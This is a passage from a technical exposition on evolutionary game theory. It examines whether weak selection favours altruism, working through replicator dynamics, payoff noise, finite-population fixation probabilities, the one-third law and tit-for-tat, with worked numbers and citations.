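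Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert simulated a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1, c = 0.5, a selection intensity of 0.9 and 10 per cent defectors at the start. Defectors take over under both equations, but they reach half the population after 7.3 generations under the standard equation and after 4.3 under the adjusted one.

### Why intensity changes only the speed

Since tanh(z) has the same sign as z, and β is positive, the altruists' share rises when Δ is positive and falls when Δ is negative, whatever the value of β. The position of any mixture at which the two types earn the same, so that Δ is zero, does not depend on β either. Wu and colleagues show more generally in *Universality of weak selection* that intensity changes the time scale of the replicator equation, but not the direction of selection or the stability of equilibria.

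For the donation game, Δ is −c in a very large population, so altruists decline from any starting point. The odds of being an altruist, x/(1 − x), shrink by a constant proportion in each generation. Their logarithm falls at the rate tanh(βc/2). To go from 50 per cent altruists to 1 per cent, the logarithm of the odds has to fall from 0 to −4.6. With c = 1, the number of generations this takes is:

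| β | Fermi rule, tanh equation | Fermi rule, small-β approximation | Moran process with exp(β × payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 919 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 92 | 48 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Under the Fermi rule, the decline takes at least 4.6 generations however strong selection is, because a defector's advantage matters only when a defector is compared with an altruist. In the Moran process the minimum is 3.9 generations, which is how long random replacement alone would take to remove altruists who never reproduce.

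The benefit b does not affect any of these figures, because it drops out of Δ in a very large population. The altruists would decline as fast with a benefit of 300 as with a benefit of 3. In the Moran process with a linear fitness map, a larger benefit would raise the average fitness F, which would slow the decline but not stop it.

The argument applies to two strategies in a single population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert give a counterexample in which males and females play a game about parental care, and no combination of strategies is best for both. The two populations have different average fitnesses, so dividing by them changes the path as well as the speed. The standard equation gives endless cycles, while the adjusted one spirals into an even mixture. In a finite Moran process, the even mixture is stable only above a critical population size. That size is smaller when selection is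 stronger, so intensity can determine whether the mixture lasts in a population of a given size.

### Intensity and mutation

Mutation gives intensity a second effect. Suppose that in each step, with probability μ, a random individual switches to the opposite strategy instead of comparing payoffs. In a very large population under the Fermi rule, the equation becomes:

dx/dt = (1 − μ) × x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) + μ(1 − 2x)

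The last term pulls the population towards an even mixture. With c = 1 and μ = 0.01, altruists settle at 44 per cent of the population when β = 0.01, at 16 per cent when β = 0.1 and at 2 per cent when β = 1. Weaker selection therefore leaves more altruists in the long run, which fits the modest reading of the claim. The ambitious reading still fails because the share never exceeds the 50 per cent that mutation alone would produce.

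This equilibrium may not describe a small population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, compared populations of 50 and 10,000 in a prisoner's dilemma with mutation. In the larger population, the share of cooperators stayed around the equation's prediction of 14 per cent at a selection intensity of 0.2 and 47 per cent at 0.01. At the same mutation rate, the population of 50 was mostly close to all defectors at the higher intensity. At the lower intensity, it behaved much as it would have without selection and was usually close to all one type or the other. They calculated that without selection, a population of size N is usually mixed when the mutation rate is above 1/(N + 2) and rarely mixed when it is below.

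### When drift can be ignored

The equation without noise is reliable only when selection acts faster than drift. With c = 1 and weak selection, the altruists' odds fall by a factor of about 2.7 every 2/β generations. Over that time, drift moves a population that starts at 50 per cent altruists by about √(1/(2βN)). The size of this random movement therefore depends on βN:

- At βN = 1, for instance ten individuals at β = 0.1, it is about 70 percentage points, so drift swamps selection.
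- At βN = 100, for instance 1,000 individuals at β = 0.1, it is about 7 points.
- At βN = 10,000, it is less than 1 point.

Hauert and McAvoy give the same criterion. They judge the strength of selection by the product of selection intensity and population size, and recover the deterministic equation when this product grows without limit. If the cost is not 1, the product should also include the cost.

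Even when βN is large, the replicator equation can be inaccurate while one type is rare. With i altruists left, selection removes about iβ/2 of them per generation, while chance changes their number by about √i. Selection dominates only if there are many more than 2/β altruists, which is 20 at β = 0.1. In a population of 1,000, the 92 generations given in the table is the time at which ten altruists remain, so the actual time will vary considerably between populations. In a population of a million, 10,000 altruists remain at that point and the figure is accurate. The equation does not apply to a lone altruist, whatever the population size, unless selection is very strong.

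The equation can also fail to predict the final outcome in games that have a stable mixture, such as the snowdrift game, in which helping is the better choice if the partner does not help. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco analysed a population of 20 whose stable mixture has nine cooperators. The population stays near the mixture for a while, but eventually one type takes over. From any starting point between 25 and 75 per cent cooperators, the chance that cooperators took over was about 15 per cent at β = 0.05 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.1. (They added up payoffs over all 19 partners, so these intensities correspond to about 1 and 2 for average payoffs.) Intensity therefore affected which type was likely to take over, although the equation puts the mixture at the same point for every β.

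Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, studied this mismatch for large Moran populations. They call the two models compatible if, among other conditions, a stable mixture in the replicator equation corresponds to a state from which either type has a real chance of taking over. In a two-player game like snowdrift, this means each type must make up exactly half of the mixture. Otherwise the more common type almost always takes over. The donation game has no such mixture, so the problem does not arise.

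No finite population is large enough for an infinite-population model to be reliable in every game. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, studied groups whose members each choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit. For any finite population larger than the group, they could construct a game in which a rare mutant earns less than everyone else but is still more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. An infinite-population model would predict that this mutant always dies out. The threshold based on βN is reliable for the donation game because the payoff gap is the same at every share of altruists.

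### Why the order of the limits matters

Theorists often combine two idealisations, weak selection and large populations. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) showed that the result can depend on which limit is taken first. If N goes to infinity first, drift has vanished by the time selection becomes weak, whereas if β goes to zero first, selection is already negligible compared with drift when the population becomes large.

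If a mutant's fitness is always 1 + s while everyone else's is 1, its fixation probability in a population of size N is approximately 1/N + s/2 when selection becomes weak before the population becomes large. If the population becomes large first, the probability is approximately s for a beneficial mutant and zero for a harmful one. Both limits approximate the same formula, the first when N|s| is small and the second when it is large. An altruist in the donation game is a harmful mutant of this kind when fitness is exp(β × payoff), because its fitness relative to a defector's is the same at every share of altruists. In a large population where altruism has a cost of c = 1, s is about −β. An altruist's fixation probability is 99.5 per cent of a neutral mutant's at βN = 0.01, 58 per cent at βN = 1 and 0.05 per cent at βN = 10.

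For the donation game, the two orders agree that selection disfavours the altruist. For other games they can disagree. Write AB for the payoff of an A-player who meets a B-player, and similarly for the other pairs. Apart from ties, selection favours a lone A-player over a neutral mutant under these conditions:

- β goes to zero first: AA + 2AB > BA + 2BB
- N goes to infinity first: AB > BB, and AA + AB is at least BA + BB

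Suppose two hunters who cooperate get 5 each, a hunter who tries alone gets 0, and anyone who stays at home gets 1. With hunting as strategy A, the first condition holds because 5 is greater than 3. The second fails because a lone hunter gets less than someone who stays at home. If β goes to zero first, drift can carry the share of hunters past the point where hunting earns more than staying at home, and selection then favors hunting. If N goes to infinity first, hunters would have to reach that point against selection in an infinite population, and the chance of that is zero.

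Any strategy that meets the second condition also meets the first, as adding its two inequalities shows. Taking β to zero first is therefore the more lenient test, which is a reason to check which order a paper used before accepting its result that weak selection favours cooperation. The order does not affect which strategy has the larger long-run share, because in both cases A has a higher fixation probability than B if AA + AB > BA + BB.

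### Rigorous limits

Recent proofs make the role of βN precise. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) contains a proof that a Moran process with any finite number of strategies converges to the replicator equation under suitable assumptions about how fast N grows and selection weakens. Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces*, extended this to infinitely many strategies, such as every possible size of gift, and included drift. They write w for the intensity in the linear map 1 − w + w × payoff. Their results for w shrinking towards zero as N grows amount to three cases:

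| What happens to w × N | Natural unit of time | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| grows without limit | 1/w generations | replicator equation without noise |
| approaches a positive constant | N generations | replicator equation with drift |
| approaches zero | N generations | drift alone |

Taking N to infinity first is an extreme form of the first case, and taking the intensity to zero first is an extreme form of the last. Selection can be weak without chance dominating. For instance, if w = 1/√N, selection becomes weaker as the population grows, yet w × N still goes to infinity and the replicator equation without noise is the correct limit.

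Almi and colleagues also proved that when selection stays at a fixed strength, the limit is the adjusted replicator equation, in which the rate of change is divided by average fitness. The theorem requires nonnegative payoffs, and strictly positive ones at w = 1, so that fitness stays above zero. The donation game violates this because an altruist who meets a defector earns −c. Adding c to every payoff fixes this for any w below 1, but at w = 1 an altruist surrounded by defectors would still have zero fitness.

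### What the equation can say about the claim

In an infinite well-mixed population with average payoffs, altruists disappear at every positive selection intensity, so the ambitious reading of the claim fails in this setting. For the modest reading, the equation without mutation can show only that altruists disappear more slowly when selection is weak.

Weak selection slows the loss of altruists in the tanh equation but does not prevent it. Over 20 generations, their share falls from 50 per cent to 48 per cent at β = 0.01, 27 per cent at β = 0.1 and 0.01 per cent at β = 1. After 1,000 generations, it is below 1 per cent even at β = 0.01. A short simulation can therefore make weak selection appear to preserve altruism, so one that compares intensities should run for a time proportional to 1/β, or until one type has taken over.

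The equation cannot test Mullon and Lehmann's explanation either, because one individual's share of an infinite population is zero and the luck that a lone altruist needs plays no part. If altruists meet each other more often than at random, to a fixed degree given by relatedness r, Δ becomes rb − c. This can be positive, but its sign is still the same at every β, so adding this assortment is not enough.

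Intensity can change who wins only if chance matters, if Δ itself depends on β, or if individuals do not compare average payoffs. Chance matters in finite populations, and on networks the intensity can affect how altruists cluster and therefore what payoffs they earn. People and animals often see only what someone earned in a single meeting. Because the Fermi curve is not a straight line, the average chance of copying over many such meetings differs from the chance of copying at the average payoff.

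## Checking whether chance in payoffs changes the result

The replicator equation in the previous section uses average payoffs. When an observer sees the outcome of only one meeting, an altruist who happened to meet another altruist looks more successful than a defector who met another defector, although defectors earn more on average. A test of the claim has to check whether such luck changes which behaviour spreads, and whether this depends on selection intensity.

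### When copying is proportional to the payoff difference

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, studied a large population in which each individual plays one game with a random partner. A random individual then compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy only if the other earned more, with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest difference the game allows. The economist Karl Schlag proposed a rule of this kind in 1998, and *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) calls it pairwise proportional imitation.

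From here on, D stands for an altruist's payoff minus a defector's in a single comparison. In the running example with b = 3 and c = 1, and half the population altruistic, D takes three values:

- 2, if the altruist met an altruist and the defector met a defector (25 per cent of comparisons)
- −1, if both met the same type (50 per cent)
- −4, if the altruist met a defector and the defector met an altruist (25 per cent)

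The largest payoff difference is 4. A defector therefore copies an altruist with probability 0.25 × 2/4, or 12.5 per cent, and an altruist copies a defector with probability 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.25 × 1, or 37.5 per cent. Defection has a net advantage of 25 percentage points, which equals the average payoff gap of 1 divided by 4. Chance in payoffs doesn't change the result because a proportional rule adds up gains and losses in the same way as an average does.

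Fontanari shows that the replicator equation follows from single payoffs as well as from average ones, both for any two-strategy game and for games in larger groups. The earlier derivation by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert assumed that individuals know average payoffs and sometimes copy someone who earned less. Fontanari's proof, which he describes as elementary and not rigorous, needs neither assumption. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, reach a similar conclusion for any number of partners. Fewer partners make payoffs more variable, but in an infinite population with a proportional rule the variation does not affect the dynamics.

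### When copying follows the Fermi rule

Fontanari also points out that the proof fails for a nonlinear rule such as the Fermi rule. As before, the chances of copying in the two directions differ by tanh(βD/2), but with single payoffs D varies between comparisons, so the equation for a very large population becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × E[tanh(βD/2)]

Here E means the average over all the values D can take. This equation averages the tanh of each payoff gap, whereas the earlier one applied tanh to the average gap. The two differ because tanh flattens out, so a very large gap counts for little more than a moderate one.

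When β is small, tanh(βD/2) is close to βD/2, so only the average of D matters. Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, proved that in finite populations under weak selection, payoffs from a single interaction lead to the same dynamics as payoffs from meeting everyone. Under strong selection, the fixation probabilities differ. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) also replaces random payoffs with fixed ones under weak selection.

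When β is very large, tanh(βD/2) is close to 1 whenever the altruist earned more and to −1 whenever it earned less. The size of the difference no longer matters, so the strategy that wins more comparisons spreads, whereas weak selection favors the strategy with the higher average payoff.

### A case where the winner changes

Suppose one strategy always earns 1, while another earns 3 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns 1.2 on average, but it loses 60 per cent of its comparisons with the sure payoff. Its net copying advantage is 0.4 tanh(β) − 0.6 tanh(β/2), which is zero at β ≈ 1.32. In per cent, the advantage is:

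| β | Individuals compare single payoffs | Individuals compare average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 1.32 | 0 | 13.1 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 46.2 |

The gamble takes over when the selection intensity β is below 1.32, and the sure payoff takes over when β is above 1.32. If individuals compared average payoffs, the gamble would take over at every β, and stronger selection would only speed this up. The conclusion that intensity changes only the speed of evolution therefore depends on the assumption that individuals compare average payoffs.

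### Why the donation game does not reverse

In the donation game, D equals −c, plus b if the altruist's partner was an altruist, minus b if the defector's partner was. When both draw their partners independently from the same population, the altruist is as likely as the defector to be the only one of the two with an altruistic partner, so D is symmetric around −c.

Chance in payoffs cannot reverse the result, because for every comparison in which luck gives the altruist an extra amount z, there is an equally likely one in which luck takes z away. Summed over the two comparisons, the altruist's net advantage is tanh(β(z − c)/2) − tanh(β(z + c)/2), which is negative for every z because tanh is increasing. Altruists therefore decline whatever their share of the population and whatever the value of β. The same argument works if individuals play several games each, and for any rule in which the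 net chance of copying rises with the payoff difference and changes sign with it.

Luck does slow the decline. The time for altruists to fall from 50 per cent of a very large population to 1 per cent, in generations, is:

| β | Average payoffs | One game each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 919 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

When payoffs vary by chance, with b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and half the population altruistic, altruists decline as fast as they would with average payoffs at β = 0.58. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, similarly found that variation in payoffs acts like a lower selection intensity when individuals have random numbers of interactions. In the donation game, when each individual plays one game, this variation can at most halve the speed of decline, however large the benefit.

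The average payoff gap also depends on whether the two individuals who compare payoffs have played each other. Hauert and Miękisz show that if each has k partners and one of them is always the competitor, the gap widens from −c to −c − b/k, because the altruist has helped its competitor. With four partners, the gap in the running example is −1.75 instead of −1. The remaining chance in payoffs is still symmetric, so altruists still decline at every β, but faster. With a single partner, no chance remains, and every altruist trails its competitor by 4.

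### When altruists meet altruists more often

The symmetry fails when altruists and defectors draw their partners from different pools. Suppose relatedness is 0.4, individuals still copy random members of a very large population, and altruists are rare. An altruist then meets another altruist 40 per cent of the time and earns 2, and otherwise earns −1. Defectors almost always earn 0. Adding 1 to every payoff makes this the same comparison as the gamble against the sure payoff, so rare altruists spread when β is below 1.32 and disappear when β is higher. When β is above about 3.7, altruists decline whatever their share of the population.

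Hamilton's rule predicts that altruists spread here, since r × b = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 is greater than c = 1. The prediction is correct only when selection is weak. Strong selection opposes altruism, and the population is too large for drift to matter, so even the ambitious reading of the claim holds in this case.

Stronger selection can also help altruists. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and a relatedness of 0.6, r × b is 0.9, which is less than c, so rare altruists decline under weak selection. But 60 per cent of the time, a rare altruist meets another altruist and earns 0.5, more than a defector's 0. Above β ≈ 2.6, rare altruists spread.

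Rare altruists generally need a relatedness above c/b to spread when selection is weak, and above one half when it is very strong. Strong selection therefore makes it harder for altruism to spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and easier if it is less. These thresholds assume that individuals compare payoffs from a single game. With more games per comparison, the strong-selection threshold moves towards c/b.

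### Public goods with thresholds

Chance in payoffs can also stop being symmetric in games with larger groups. In a linear public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to a pot that the group shares. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) notes that when two players from different groups are compared, their shares of the public good do not cancel. Chance is still symmetric in this game, however, because each player is equally likely to have had the more generous co-players. The payoff difference between contributing and not contributing is also the same in every group, so contributors cannot gain from strong selection.

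That protection disappears when the benefit requires a minimum number of contributors. Suppose individuals form random groups of three, contributing costs 1, and everyone in the group receives 1.8 if at least two members contribute. Contributors earn less than defectors on average whatever share of the population contributes, and the gap is smallest, 0.1, when half do. A contributor's group then succeeds 75 per cent of the time and a defector's group 25 per cent. A contributor earns more than a defector only if its group succeeds and the defector's fails, which happens in 56 per cent of comparisons.

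At this share, contributors decline when β is below about 1.4 and increase when it is above. Under very strong selection they increase whenever they make up between 34 and 66 per cent of the population, and a mixture with 66 per cent contributors is stable. Strong selection helps contributors here, contrary to the claim. The example is not altruism in the strict sense, though, because a contributor sometimes benefits from its own contribution by bringing its group up to the threshold.

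Vaccination is a more practical case, since each vaccinated person also protects others. *Vaccination dynamics of age-structured populations in higher-order social networks* (2024) models people who compare individual outcomes through the Fermi rule. Weak selection leads to the Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain by switching. When vaccination costs little relative to infection, strong selection pushes vaccination below that level, because most unvaccinated people escape infection and each looks better off than someone who got vaccinated. If a vaccine costs a tenth as much as an infection, vaccination under weak selection settles where the unvaccinated have a 10 per cent risk of infection. In the limit of strong selection, and for a sufficiently infectious disease, vaccination falls until that risk is 50 per cent.

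### Shocks that affect everyone at once

So far, luck has differed between individuals. A drought or a recession changes payoffs for the whole population at the same time. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, modelled this by adding a random shock to the payoff matrix in each step. The shock has a mean of zero, and everyone still earns an average payoff from meeting the whole population. Fitness is exp(β × payoff), and individuals reproduce under a Moran process. For a large population and weak selection, they derived a corrected replicator equation:

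dx/dt = βx(1 − x) × [Δ + β(½ − x)V]

Δ is the average payoff gap between altruists and defectors, as before, and V is the variance that the shocks add to it. The new term helps whichever type is in the minority. A bad shock can take away only the few chances a rare type has to reproduce, while a good one can multiply them several times over. Wang and colleagues compare this to the storage effect in ecology, where changing conditions allow species to coexist because no species does best all the time.

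For the donation game, they examined shocks that change every payoff in proportion to its size. If the standard deviation of the shock is ν times the payoff, a stable mixture exists when the selection intensity β is greater than 2/(cν²), and altruists then make up ½ − 1/(βν²c) of the population. With c = 1 and ν = 2, altruists disappear at any intensity below 0.5 and make up 25 per cent of the population at β = 1. Their share can never exceed one half in a large population.

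At a fixed level of noise, strong selection sustains altruists and weak selection does not, which contradicts even the modest reading of the claim. But the noise must be very large. At ν = 2, the shock reverses the sign of every payoff in 31 per cent of steps, so altruists gain by helping in those steps. At β = 0.01, altruists survive only if the standard deviation is more than 14 times the payoff. Altruists persist in this model because they sometimes gain by helping, and few real costs are likely to change sign so often.

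Wang and colleagues derived the equation for weak selection but found it a good approximation for stronger selection too. In a coordination game, where the best choice is to match one's partner, raising the selection intensity did not change the number of equilibria and moved their positions little. The approximation is less accurate for the donation game. When the equation predicts 25 per cent altruists, the exact average over normally distributed shocks gives about 23 per cent at β = 0.1 and about 15 per cent at β = 1. The threshold for survival is more robust. The average fitness of a rare altruist relative to a defector is exp(−βc + β²ν²c²/2), which exceeds 1 exactly when β is greater than 2/(cν²).

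This effect depends on the update rule. Wang and colleagues found it under other rules based on fitness, but not under the Fermi rule, where individuals compare payoffs in pairs. This follows from the symmetry argument, since a symmetric shock to the payoff gap leaves D symmetric around −c, so altruists decline at every β. The Fermi rule and the exponential Moran process give the same fixation probabilities when payoffs are fixed, but not when shocks affect everyone. A modeller who expects such shocks therefore has to decide whether behaviour spreads through births or through payoff comparisons.

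The results hold when shocks persist for a few steps, as long as the environment changes much faster than the population does. If the environment changes much more slowly than the population, a population playing a prisoner's dilemma spends most of its time close to all defectors or all altruists, depending on the current state of the environment.

Small populations are subject to drift as well as payoff shocks. A lone altruist can then be more likely to take over than a lone defector, provided that the shocks give the payoff gap between the two a larger variance when the partner is a defector than when the partner is an altruist. In the donation game under weak selection, this requires β times the difference between the two variances to exceed 12c. Higher selection intensity makes this condition easier to meet, which Wang and colleagues note seems to contradict earlier results. Shocks proportional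 to payoffs never meet the condition, because the payoff gap is c with either kind of partner and the two variances are therefore equal.

### Populations that change in size

All the models so far keep the population size fixed, so a population of altruists is no larger than a population of defectors. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, births and deaths are random. Producers release a substance that helps every individual nearby to reproduce, and non-producers use it without making any. Making the substance lowers a producer's birth rate by a fraction ε. Crowding limits growth, and a population of only producers settles at a larger size, N_P, than a population of only non-producers, N_D.

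Without the randomness, non-producers always take over. The outcome changes when the cost is small and chance matters. At a cost of zero, a lone mutant is neutral, so a producer among non-producers takes over with probability 1/N_D, and a non-producer among producers with probability 1/N_P, which is smaller. The larger population is harder to invade. With a cost, Constable and colleagues' condition for producers to remain the better invaders can be written as:

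ε < ln(N_P/N_D)/N_D

The cost must be below 0.4 per cent of the birth rate if there are 100 non-producers and 150 producers, and below 0.04 per cent if there are 1,000 and 1,500. The cost ε plays the same role as β × c, so the condition requires selection to be weak relative to drift. Random shocks to payoffs help altruists most when selection is strong, while random changes in population size help them only when it is weak.

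This is a reversal only in the comparison between altruists and defectors. A costly producer is still less likely to take over a population of non-producers than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/N_D, so the stronger reading of the claim fails. The advantage may also disappear in the long run. If every individual is equally likely to mutate, a larger population produces more mutants, and at zero cost this exactly cancels its greater resistance to each one. Constable and colleagues left mutation out of their model and expected that including it would complicate the result.

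Dividing the population into many small patches makes the effect stronger. If individuals rarely move between patches and the shared substance does not spread, producers can bear twice the cost given by the formula, with N_P and N_D now counting the individuals in one patch. Producer patches resist invaders better and send out more migrants, because they hold more individuals. The effect can then occur even when the total population is very large, as long as each patch is small. If individuals or the substance move too freely, the advantage disappears.

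Constable and colleagues compared the model with yeast, some strains of which make an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. In an experiment on agar plates, a strain that did not make the enzyme started at 1 per cent of the population and declined to undetectable levels after about 800 generations. This agrees with the model, but the same result would be expected if producers on a plate grow next to other producers and share the sugar mainly among themselves.

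## Calculating an altruist's chance of taking over a finite population

The most direct way to test the claim is to calculate how a lone altruist's fixation probability changes with selection intensity. An exact formula for this probability exists for any process in which the number of altruists changes by at most one per step, such as the Moran process and the Fermi rule. The formula does not cover models like the Wright-Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the old one all at once.

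### The general formula

Let T+(i) and T−(i) be the chances that the number of altruists rises from i to i + 1, or falls to i − 1, in one step, and let γ(i) be T−(i)/T+(i). Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the fixation probability from these ratios as follows:

1. Write φ(i) for the chance that i altruists eventually take over. It equals the average of that chance after the next step: φ(i) = T+(i)φ(i + 1) + T−(i)φ(i − 1) + [1 − T+(i) − T−(i)]φ(i).
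2. Rearrange this to get φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]. Each further altruist therefore adds γ(i) times as much to the chance as the one before.
3. Since φ(0) = 0, the first altruist adds φ(1), which is the fixation probability ρ. The second adds ργ(1), the third ργ(1)γ(2), and so on.
4. Since φ(N) = 1, all these additions sum to 1.

Dividing by the sum gives:

ρ = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)]

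Without selection, every γ is 1, so the bracket contains N ones and ρ is 1/N. A lone defector among N − 1 altruists takes over exactly when the altruists do not, so its fixation probability is the last of the additions, ρ × γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1).

### The donation game

Under the Fermi rule, and under the Moran process with exponential fitness, γ(i) = exp(−βΔ(i)), where Δ(i) is an altruist's payoff minus a defector's when there are i altruists. In the donation game the altruist is always behind by the same amount, d = c + b/(N − 1), so γ = exp(βd) at every step. The bracket becomes a geometric series, and the formula reduces to:

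ρ = (exp(βd) − 1) / (exp(Nβd) − 1)

A lone defector is exp((N − 1)βd) times as likely to take over as a lone altruist. The altruists' long-run share is therefore:

1 / (1 + exp((N − 1)βd))

This share assumes that mutations are rare, which here means a rate far below 1/N², or one in 10,000 for a population of 100. With N = 100, b = 3 and c = 1, d is 1.03 and the formulas give:

| β | Lone altruist takes over | Lone defector takes over | Altruists' long-run share |
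|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.0159 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.0000036 | 0.098 | 0.004% |

In the general formula, γ is greater than 1 at any positive β, so the bracket exceeds N and ρ falls below 1/N, a neutral mutant's chance of taking over. As in the earlier population of ten, weaker selection only reduces the altruist's disadvantage.

A larger benefit lowers an altruist's chance of taking over, because an altruist helps every rival but never itself. The exponent in the long-run share, (N − 1)βd, equals β((N − 1)c + b), so it grows with the benefit b as well as the cost c. In a population of 100 at β = 0.01, raising b from 3 to 300 lowers the altruist's fixation probability from 0.0057 to 0.0007.

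Altruists must start as a majority to have a better than even chance of taking over, and the majority they need grows with the selection intensity β. The chance that i altruists take over a population of N is (exp(iβd) − 1)/(exp(Nβd) − 1). In the population of 100, a better than even chance requires 63 altruists at β = 0.01 and 94 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, even 99 altruists lose to a single defector 64 per cent of the time.

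Traulsen and colleagues checked the formula in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* by simulating a population of 20 individuals 10,000 times from each starting point, and the results matched it closely. Their payoffs correspond to b = 2 and c = 1, summed over all 19 partners. With these payoffs, ten altruists facing ten defectors have an 11 per cent chance of taking over at β = 0.01 and about a 1 in 1.3 billion chance at β = 0.1.

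### Tit-for-tat, where selection can help

Repeated games give a very different result. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Reciprocity is not altruism in the strict sense, but it shows what the formula looks like when a cooperative strategy can gain from selection. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, studied tit-for-tat against constant defection. In each round a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over ten rounds the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

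| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors earns 9, while the defectors average 10.04. With i tit-for-tat players, their average payoff minus the defectors' is Δ(i) = (17i − 120)/99. Tit-for-tat therefore earns less than defection until it has eight players, and it needs drift to reach that number.

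Under the Fermi rule, the lone player's fixation probability is 0.012 at β = 0.001 and 0.026 at β = 0.01. It peaks at about 0.044 near β = 0.1, more than four times the neutral value of 0.01. It then declines as selection gets stronger, falling below 0.01 at β ≈ 0.72 and reaching 0.004 at β = 1. Mild selection leaves enough drift for a few players to reach the barrier, and favors them once they are past it. These payoffs are totals over ten rounds. With the average payoff per round, the same probabilities would occur at intensities ten times as large, and the peak would be at β ≈ 1.

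The best intensity also depends on population size. At β = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the lone player's fixation probability is 0.0008, below the neutral 0.001, because the barrier is now 61 players instead of eight. Nowak and colleagues found that, at a given intensity, selection favours tit-for-tat most in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, helping a partner means helping a large part of the competition, while in a very large one, selection against the rare strategy is too strong to overcome by luck.

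They also proposed a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. In an infinite population, constant defection is stable against tit-for-tat because a rare tit-for-tat player earns less. In a finite population, a strategy is stable if a lone mutant both has lower fitness than the residents and is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In a population of 100 under the Fermi rule, constant defection meets the first condition at every β but the second only above β ≈ 0.72, so whether it counts as stable depends on the intensity of selection.

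### The one-third law

Nowak and colleagues used the one-third rule to explain why weak selection favours tit-for-tat even though the strategy starts at a disadvantage. The rule follows from the general formula when β is small.

Each product γ(1)…γ(k) is then close to 1 − β[Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)]. When these products are added up for k from 1 to N − 1, Δ(1) appears N − 1 times, Δ(2) appears N − 2 times, and Δ(N − 1) only once. The bracket in the formula is therefore approximately

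N − β × [(N − 1)Δ(1) + (N − 2)Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)]

and a lone mutant beats the neutral 1/N if the weighted sum of payoff gaps is positive. The gaps at low numbers of mutants weigh most, because every attempt to take over has to pass through those numbers, while few attempts get far enough for the later ones to matter.

With these weights, the average number of mutants is (N + 1)/3. In a two-player game the payoff gap changes linearly with the number of mutants, so its weighted average is the gap at that average number. Weak selection therefore favours a lone mutant if its strategy would earn more than the rival strategy when (N + 1)/3 individuals used it, which is about a third of a large population. Traulsen and Hauert's intuition for this is that a mutant meets its own type in about a third of its interactions over the course of an invasion.

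Weak selection favours tit-for-tat in a population of 100 because the barrier of eight players is far below the limit of 33.7. In a large population, the barrier for a game of n rounds is a fraction 1/(2n − 3) of the population, which is below one third when n is greater than 3. Small populations need longer games. The game must last more than 6.75 rounds on average with four individuals, and more than 10.5 with three.

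Under the law, selection does not favour altruists in the donation game, because an altruist earns less than a defector whether altruists make up one per cent of the population or 99.

The law applies only when selection is weak, and it fails at a lower intensity when the barrier is higher. In a population of 100, it predicts that tit-for-tat has an advantage over a neutral mutant with either ten rounds or four. With ten rounds, the advantage lasts up to β ≈ 0.72. With four rounds, the barrier rises to 22 players and the advantage ends at β ≈ 0.1.

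### Four tests of being favoured

McAvoy and colleagues apply the two comparisons described earlier, with pure drift and with a slight change in intensity, both to a strategy's fixation probability ρ(β) and to its long-run share. This gives four tests:

- The strategy beats a neutral mutant: ρ(β) > ρ(0).
- A slight increase in intensity would raise its chance: the slope of ρ at β is positive.
- It beats its rival: ρ(β) is greater than the rival's fixation probability, so its long-run share is above one half.
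- A slight increase in intensity would raise its long-run share.

The donation game fails all four tests at every β, so nobody who studied it alone would notice that they can disagree. Tit-for-tat in a population of 100 shows the disagreement clearly:

| β | Fixation probability | Beats a neutral mutant | Higher chance if β rises | Beats its rival | Larger share if β rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
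| 0.01 | 0.026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.032 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.004 | no | no | yes | yes |

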